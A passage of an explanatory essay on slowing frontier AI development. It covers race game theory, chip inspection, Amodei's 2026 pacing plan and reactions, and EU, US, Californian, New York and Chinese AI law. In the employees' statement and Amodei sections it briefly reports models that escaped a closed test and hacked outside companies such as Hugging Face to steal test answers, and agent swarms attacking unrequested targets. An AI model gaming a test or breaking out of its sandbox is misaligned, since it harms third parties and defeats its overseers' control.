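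Suppose first that this probability is 10%. A country that races alone can expect a payoff of 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 = 62. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| 10% risk of disaster | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 50, 50 | 8, 62 |
| **A races** | 62, 8 | 35, 35 |

A does better by racing whether B slows (62 rather than 50) or races (35 rather than 8). B reasons the same way, so both race and get 35, although each would have preferred the 50 from both slowing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the term for the AI race.

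Now suppose that the probability is 30%.

| 30% risk of disaster | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 50, 50 | −16, 26 |
| **A races** | 26, −16 | 5, 5 |

Racing is still a country's best choice if its rival races, but no longer if its rival holds back, because a lone racer gets only 26. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare for fear that the other will. Each country prefers to slow down if it trusts the other to do the same.

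With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster exceeds one in six. If disaster means a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold is about 3%. People who disagree about whether rivals can cooperate may therefore be disagreeing about how likely a disaster is, or how bad it would be.

A also needs less trust in B as the danger rises. At a 20% risk, A should slow down only if it thinks B is at least 80% likely to slow down too. That threshold falls to about 47% at a 30% risk and 20% at a 50% risk. But both sides have to see the danger. If Washington believes the risk is 30% and Beijing believes it is 10%, Beijing will race whatever Washington does, so Washington should race too. Persuading a rival that the danger is real may therefore help more than promising to slow down.

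Inspection can deter cheating even if inspectors miss some of it and neither country becomes more worried about the risk. Suppose the risk is again 10%, and inspectors who catch a cheat do so early enough for the other country to start racing and keep level. The cheat then gets 35 instead of 62. If the chance of being caught is above 44%, cheating is worth less on average than the 50 from keeping the agreement.

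In the tables, one racer is assumed to be as dangerous as two. But if followers depend on copying the leader, slowing alone might reduce the risk from 30% to 10%. The country that slowed would then get 8, rather than the 5 it would get from racing. It would still lose the competition, so each country would want the other to be the one to slow down.

Real races also last for years, so countries can begin with a small step and see whether the other side responds. Under Irving's conditional pause, for example, a company stops training and resumes if rivals do not follow.

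### What inspectors could check

Inspection has a mixed record in arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles, and inspectors watched them eliminate nearly 2,700. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

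AI chips, like missiles, are easier to track than germs. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and training a leading model takes a great many of them. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, use roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes, so they are hard to hide from satellites and power companies. An international register could record where each new chip goes.

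In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes how inspectors could also check what chips are doing. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check the record. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If a developer secretly uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 random chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one chip used for that run, however many chips the developer owns.

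| Question | What inspection could show |
|---|---|
| Is a large data centre operating at this site? | Usually yes, from satellite images and electricity use |
| Do the registered chips match the declared training run? | Probably, if the chips keep reliable records |
| Does the country have other chips? | Only in part, since smugglers and older stocks may have escaped the register |
| Has somebody found a way to train the same model with far fewer chips? | No |
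| Is the finished model safe? | No, because a record of its training does not reveal how it will behave |

The fourth question gets harder the longer an agreement lasts. If better methods halve the necessary computing power every year, after five years a training run needs one thirty-second as many chips, and inspectors have to look for much smaller sites. Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore restrict research as well as chips, but a few people can continue research in their heads and on laptops.

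Different limits on AI development also need different kinds of inspection. Inspectors could check a ban on very large training runs by counting chips. A limit on how soon a company may use a new model to improve the next one would require someone with access to the company's internal records, because the same chips could be serving customers or doing AI research. An American company might accept such an inspector, but it is much harder to imagine American inspectors reading a Chinese company's internal records, or the reverse.

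### The employees' statement

In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI development. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. The fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better ones faster than people can check the results.

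In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to the security test they were taking, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, lists 1,134 signatories from the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were more than 1,300, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

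The open letter that the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a coordinated slowdown, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. It says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. Such tools would have option value, like the brakes that Carlsmith wants. The modest request also made it easier for people who disagree about whether slowing is necessary yet to sign, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of support for an actual slowdown.

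### Amodei changes his mind

On 12 September Amodei went further and wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

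Neither reason addresses his January argument that rivals would keep going. He had instead come to see the danger as greater. In terms of the game, he had moved from the low-risk table towards the high-risk one, where restraint makes sense if others can be persuaded to join.

Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, to confirm that it is keeping its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law usually forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Third, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, writes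 that the plan is the first in which an AI company promised to act alone, but calls the unilateral measures modest.

Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any serious way, so studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about laboratory research but a less convincing one about institutions, because governments could have used the time to develop ways to monitor chips and inspect companies. According to the July statement, these were still missing three years later.

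### Support and opposition

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported pacing and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

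Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every company already has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely, and faces "significant liability" if it does not. Huang likewise thought each company should pace itself until it had a product the market would appreciate.

Zuckerberg was right that a company can act without waiting for its rivals. Axios reports that OpenAI paused its own training in response to the Hugging Face breach. But the incentive he described had not prevented the breach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a 29 September *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside safety warnings months before the models began hacking outsiders. Liability also does little to deter a company from risking damage that could cost more than it owns.

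President Trump also opposed slowing down. On the same day, he promised not to "stifle" AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

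Zuckerberg's Meta and Huang's Nvidia signed the agreement alongside Amodei's Anthropic, which suggests that it demanded little. It gives each company a reason to check its own models but no assurance that the others will wait, and a country or company in a stag hunt needs that assurance.

### Do the leaders want rules that protect them?

The political scientist Dave Karpf makes the charge of self-interest most fully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and already did the testing and auditing that Amodei wanted the government to require. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. Altman, by contrast, said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions".

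Karpf also doubts that evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent. If the company pays them well, they depend on it, and if they earn a fifth of what its staff do, they will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the law requires banks to admit those supervisors. He thinks the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the fraudulent energy company Enron.

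Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wants laws that would bind Anthropic, which partly answers Karpf's point about banks. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for a law, including a speed limit on self-improvement. On 30 November he added to Anthropic's sacrifices. The company adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, and it postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The wait may grow longer, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees moved to safety work and that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial".

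Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the 14-day delay is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants written into law, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage. That fits Karpf's view, but it would also fit a belief that a safer company will earn more.

Asking whom each rule would hurt is a better test of the charge that regulation protects the leading companies. Compulsory audits are cheap for a company that already has them and expensive for a newcomer, so they do protect the leaders. But a waiting period on self-improvement would most hurt the companies whose models are best at AI research, including Anthropic. A general slowdown could preserve a leader's position if its rivals also slowed down, or let them catch up if they didn't.

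Opponents of a slowdown also have commercial interests. A slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips, and Meta might find it harder to catch up under an agreement that limited everyone. Pacing also has supporters with no company to protect. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. The companies' self-interest is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

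### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's access to chips. He has reasons for wanting both, since a larger lead lets the United States be cautious with less risk of being overtaken. China may see the plan as a request to accept second place. Baruch's plan had a similar weakness, because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

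The two governments did begin to talk. During a Chinese state visit in September, they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, and on a regular dialogue about AI. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included this.

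China's wording is compatible with developing AI as fast as possible, as long as somebody remains in charge. It sets no limit on the pace of development and includes nothing an inspector could measure. The hotline may be more useful than it sounds, because each side could use it to learn about accidents in the other's laboratories. In the game, countries that see the danger as low have no reason to slow down, and reports of real accidents might change that.

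In early December 2026, no agreement obliged any company or country to slow down. Amodei still considered a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". OpenAI had echoed Anthropic's call for guardrails (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but the White House accord remained voluntary. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety work by January. Its competitors have not promised to wait with it.

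## How far do AI laws follow either stance?

People often describe Europe as precautionary and the United States as permissive, as Gardels did with his two slogans about building and regulating. The best comparison of how the two regulated risks before AI found almost no difference in precaution on average. AI laws differ more, but nearly all mix the two stances.

### Europe and America before AI

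Most comparisons rely on a few well-known disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food. In *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) instead chose 100 risks at random from a list of 2,878. They compiled that list by combining lists of risks from research published since 1970 and merging duplicates.

Two researchers separately scored each risk for every year from 1970 to 2004, giving it +1 if European rules were stricter, −1 if American rules were stricter, and 0 if the two were equal or impossible to compare. They then agreed on a result and on how confident they were in it. A side that regulated first counted as stricter every year until the other caught up, so the scores reflect early action as well as strictness.

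The average was −0.02, or +0.04 after weighting for confidence. Neither figure differs from zero by more than chance could explain.

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe stricter throughout | 11 |
| United States stricter throughout | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Back and forth, or another pattern | 12 |

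The first row is somewhat too high, because it includes 12 risks for which the researchers found no rules on either side.

According to an article in The Regulatory Review, American rules were usually stricter from 1960 to 1990, and European rules have usually been stricter since. Hammitt and colleagues found only a slight shift toward stricter European rules, equivalent to three to six of the 100 risks moving from stricter regulation in America to stricter regulation in Europe. The two accounts could both be right if Europe became stricter about a few large risks, since the study gave every risk the same weight. The study also compared written rules but not their enforcement.

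Fabry and Garbasso (2014) write in *The Reality of Precaution* that a later book, co-edited by Wiener, found that the United States and Europe each apply precaution selectively. They may still differ in how they make decisions. According to the Scholars Strategy Network, American procedures increasingly require very strong proof of harm before the government can impose new rules on business, while EU officials can act on the precautionary principle.

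### Precaution and innovation in EU law

The EU's treaties do not define the precautionary principle, and European judges have extended it from environmental policy to health. In 1998, for example, the Court of Justice upheld a ban on exporting British beef during the "mad cow" crisis, although scientists were unsure how dangerous the meat was.

In February 2000 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published guidance on using the principle. Officials should first evaluate the science as fully as possible. If it leaves reasonable grounds for concern, any measure they take should be:

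- proportionate to the level of protection they want, without aiming for zero risk
- consistent with measures for similar risks, and free of discrimination
- based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting
- open to review when new evidence arrives
- clear about who must supply that evidence

The guidance notes that companies already bear the burden of proof where the law requires approval before sale, as with medicines and pesticides. Elsewhere, it lets officials shift the burden to companies case by case, but sets no general rule. This is close to the Rio wording and far from Blackwelder's demand for certainty.

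The innovation principle has a weaker legal position than the precautionary principle. EU ministers endorsed it in 2016, and under the Commission's handbook for drafting laws, officials should examine how a proposal would affect research and innovation. But the principle is not in the EU treaties and the EU institutions have no agreed definition of it, so it only guides officials, and companies cannot enforce it in court.

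### What the AI Act forbids, checks and leaves alone

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, follows the precautionary principle only in part. It sorts AI mainly by use, and whether a use is allowed by default depends on its category. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, however, describes the Act as a product of the principle (AEI, 2024).

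The European Commission lists nine forbidden practices, including harmful manipulation, scoring people on their social behaviour, reading emotions at work or school, and collecting images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. Several have exceptions. Police may sometimes use live face recognition in public places, for instance to find a missing child.

High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams, deciding who gets a loan and examining visa applications. Before selling a system for such a use, its provider will have to assess and reduce the risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does.

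However, providers mostly check this proof themselves. Among the sensitive uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an assessment by an outside body. The maker of a program that sorts job applications checks its own work, signs a declaration and starts selling, though authorities can demand the documents later. A drug company, by contrast, needs a regulator's approval before the first sale.

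Providers of general-purpose models need no approval either. They must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The Act presumes that a model is in the most capable group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate models, order corrections and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

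This threshold is precautionary, because the duties begin before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. The default is still permission.

People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must be labelled. The Act sets no requirements for most other AI, such as spam filters and video games. It also sets none for military systems or for research and testing before a product reaches the market. It is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only in its own laboratories to build a successor, the activity Amodei wants to slow down.

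AEI also describes a proposed companion law on liability, under which courts would sometimes have presumed that an AI company was at fault. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### The 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most sensitive uses and a year later for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The official reason is that the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the authorities to apply them. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) also presents the changes as a way to make Europe more competitive.

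Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the amendment through Parliament, said it extended timelines "while preserving the AI Act's architecture", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The text does preserve it, but the delay showed that lawmakers preferred to allow high-risk systems by default. Without standards, they could have kept these systems off the market until companies had a clear way to show that they met the requirements, but they postponed the requirements and let companies keep selling.

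Systems already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the duties begin, and it favours old systems over new ones regardless of which are safer.

The amendment also added the ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

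"Nudification" apps were already in wide use, so this ban responded to a known harm, and accelerationists who accept rules against proven harms could support it. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 leaves the tools legal but punishes people who publish such images and makes websites remove them within 48 hours of a complaint.

The EU's approach could prevent the images from being made at all, if authorities can enforce it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and a day later nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but the sites' continued availability shows why written rules are a poor measure of how cautious a society is.

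On 16 November two groups that advise the Commission, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, warned against weakening existing laws. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough for AI. They would let low-risk applications advance faster but require stronger testing and human oversight for "high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult-to-reverse deployments". They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies that make it.

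Their advice is not binding, but it suggests a useful change to the Act, which sorts systems mainly by what people use them for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk under the Act but easy to switch off, while an AI agent that runs much of a company's software might fall outside the high-risk list and be very hard to remove. Option value is a reason to apply the stricter test to the agent.

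### Federal policy in the United States

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, directed federal agencies to find and remove rules that hold AI back, and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding whether to give that state AI-related funding. But it also called for government experts to test the most advanced models for national security risks, and for stricter screening of customers who order synthetic DNA. These exceptions resemble the ones Thierer allows for catastrophic harm.

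No general US federal law requires a company to show that an AI system is safe before selling it. Existing laws still apply, and some are precautionary. A company that sells AI for reading hospital scans normally needs the FDA's permission first, so it faces similar requirements in America and Europe. The difference is much larger for software that sorts job applications. In the EU, its provider will have to meet the high-risk requirements before selling it. Under American federal law, the employer can simply use it, and a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination has to complain afterwards and produce evidence.

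Congress has repeatedly considered overriding state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, but in December 2025 Trump used one to order the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome.

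Later proposals offered some federal regulation in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also require twice-yearly audits of the leading AI companies, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

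A Senate draft in September went further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The power to block models would be strongly precautionary if developers had to show that their models were safe, but much less so if officials had to show that they were dangerous.

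These were two of many proposals. Bullis (2026) counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. None had replaced the state laws by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the Democratic gains in November's elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now but thinks the gains could lead to a federal standard.

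### California and New York

After California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, the state passed a milder law, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties fall only on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

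Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Unlike most AI rules, it explicitly covers models that a company uses only internally, and it requires large developers to submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from such use to the state.

A developer has to say how it manages these risks but need not prove that its model is safe. The state has little basis for action against a developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it. If a developer breaks its plan, the state has to prove this in court, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum penalty for general-purpose models would be about $300 million.

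New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee them. The version legislators first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped this ban, which was the only provision that could have kept a model off the market.

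Both laws are good examples of weak precaution because they require fairly cheap measures against a serious harm that nobody has yet proved. They also generate evidence, so a stricter law could later be based on real incidents rather than forecasts. Accelerationists can reasonably object to fifty different versions of such a law, but that is an argument for a single national law.

### Approval in China

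China's rules are further from America's than Europe's are. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public an AI service able to influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the government. In practice the filing works as a licence, because companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. The burden of proof is on the company, which has to satisfy the regulator.

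A technical standard from 2024 requires a model to refuse at least 95% of sample questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Few other AI rules set numerical limits on both missed hazards and false alarms.

China's chatbot rules mainly address political hazards. They require output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine the state. They exempt research and internal use, so a company can develop a more powerful model without the approval required for public release. China combines strict control over chatbot output with a policy of rapid AI development.

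### The laws side by side

The table shows the laws as of December 2026 and notes any later starting dates. The most precautionary defaults apply to particular uses of AI and to services for the public. Neither the EU nor any of the American laws in the table requires developers to get approval before releasing the most capable models, which are the focus of fears about human extinction.

| Law | Default | Burden of proof | Trigger |
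|---|---|---|---|
| EU, forbidden practices | Prohibited | Authorities must show that a system or use falls under a ban | One of nine listed practices |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | No sale until the system meets the requirements | Provider, usually by assessing itself | A listed use, or a safety role in certain regulated products |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Allowed, with duties | Provider must assess and reduce risks; the AI Office must establish a violation | Training above 10^25 calculations, or a Commission decision |
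| EU, most other AI | Allowed | Whoever alleges a breach of other laws | None under the AI Act, apart from some labelling duties |
| United States, federal | Allowed, except where laws for particular products require approval | Usually the government or the injured person | A breach of existing law, or a regulated product such as a medical device |
| California | Allowed, with duties to publish and report | Developer must describe its precautions; the state must prove a violation | Training above 10^26 calculations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million |
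| New York (from January 2027) | Allowed, with duties to publish and report | As in California | Similar to California |
| China, generative AI for the public | No launch until the government accepts the filing | Provider, who must satisfy the regulator | A public service able to influence opinion |

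## Can one policy combine the two stances?

AI laws already mix permission with precaution, partly because legislators had to compromise. Some people have combined the two deliberately. Bostrom, for example, advises building superintelligence quickly and pausing briefly before releasing it. Four other proposals are to speed up protective technologies, tie safeguards to test results, let outsiders test models before release, and prepare society to absorb damage.

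### Speeding up protection

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against natural disasters or other technologies. He thought people would sooner or later build almost any technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. For example, a quick way to make vaccines is much more useful before someone can engineer a virus than five years afterwards.

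Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built d/acc on this idea. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a pandemic in 2042. A software update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, buildings filter their air, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when a tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease disappears in two months.

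This could work because partial defences multiply. Suppose each infected person would infect 2.5 others. If filtered air prevents 40% of infections, the number falls to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that cut the infections they pass on by 60%, it falls to 0.96, and the outbreak shrinks. Neither measure would be enough alone. But if each infected person would infect 5 others, the same defences only reduce the number to 1.9, and someone designing a virus could aim for that. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei also warns that attackers have a strong advantage in biology.

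Air filters can't be used to spread disease, but a general-purpose AI model that finds software flaws can help people exploit them as well as repair them. Developers cannot speed up one use without speeding up the other. They can still give defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Two months may be enough for a large bank to repair its systems, but probably not for a small hospital. If the threat were a pathogen, two months would be too short to vaccinate the world.

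Buterin would also separate AI tools that humans regularly direct from AI that acts autonomously. That distinction is hard to maintain too, because the same model can answer questions or work alone for hours, depending on the software around it. Differential development is therefore easier to apply to filters, vaccines and secure computers than to AI models.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence might be only about six years away, too soon for most of these defences. He suggests legal liability for AI users, developers and service providers, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, to give those owners a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would favour a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every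 week. Each approval would cover every chip at once, so no government could exempt its own army. Buterin considers this a stopgap, because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

### Promises with a trigger

Under a conditional commitment, a company keeps developing AI until a stated capability or test result requires it to add a safeguard or stop. Accelerationists get progress without a general delay, and advocates of precaution get action before anyone suffers harm.

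Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is the best-known example. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

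The company kept its commitment on safeguards. In May 2025 it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, including filters for content about chemical and biological weapons, although it wasn't sure the model had reached the threshold. But in February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires public risk reports every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

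Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the end. Second, governments had put competitiveness first. Third, one company could not provide some of the safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers. The company also mentioned "heightened competition", according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

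The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus when he sailed past the sirens. Unlike Odysseus, whose crew had orders not to untie him, Anthropic could release itself.

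Other companies have kept similar freedom. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since holding back achieves less once a similar model is available. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) notes that the companies also write their own thresholds and judge their own compliance. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported on an outside review that found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

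Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety measures could keep up. The company had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, and Amodei describes its recent steps as voluntary. Since a company may abandon a promise to pause and may also pause without one, such promises are a poor basis for rivals' plans. A law with the same triggers would be more reliable, but it would still need a test that could show when a model had met them.

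### Testing by outsiders

Until 2026 Amodei mainly supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures. He feared that stricter rules written too early would miss the main dangers. In his experience with Anthropic's policy, requirements that matter very little can take up 95% of the effort. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to regulate AI like aircraft.

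Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model, but only because of these dangers. The testers could work for a public agency or private organisations the government had authorised.

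In the same essay, Amodei asks for faster approval of the medicines AI helps to discover. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions of toxicity, and simulated control groups in place of some patients, once these methods work. He is cautious about AI itself but closer to the accelerationists about its products. That makes sense where a bad drug would harm only the people who take it. But regulators who rely on AI predictions would need their own evidence that the predictions are accurate.

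In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would provide most of the money, and independent experts would sit on the board. The body would choose which models to test based on their abilities, whereas Amodei would choose based on computing power. It would update its tests perhaps every three months and eventually keep some secret, so that developers could not train models to pass them. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

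Even on assumptions that favour speed, a small reduction in risk would justify a 30-day review. By the earlier calculation for existing people, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.8 percentage points, so a 30-day delay needs a reduction of only about 0.06 points. However, if developers had to wait for each model's approval before using it to build the next, the delays would add up to 300 days over ten generations.

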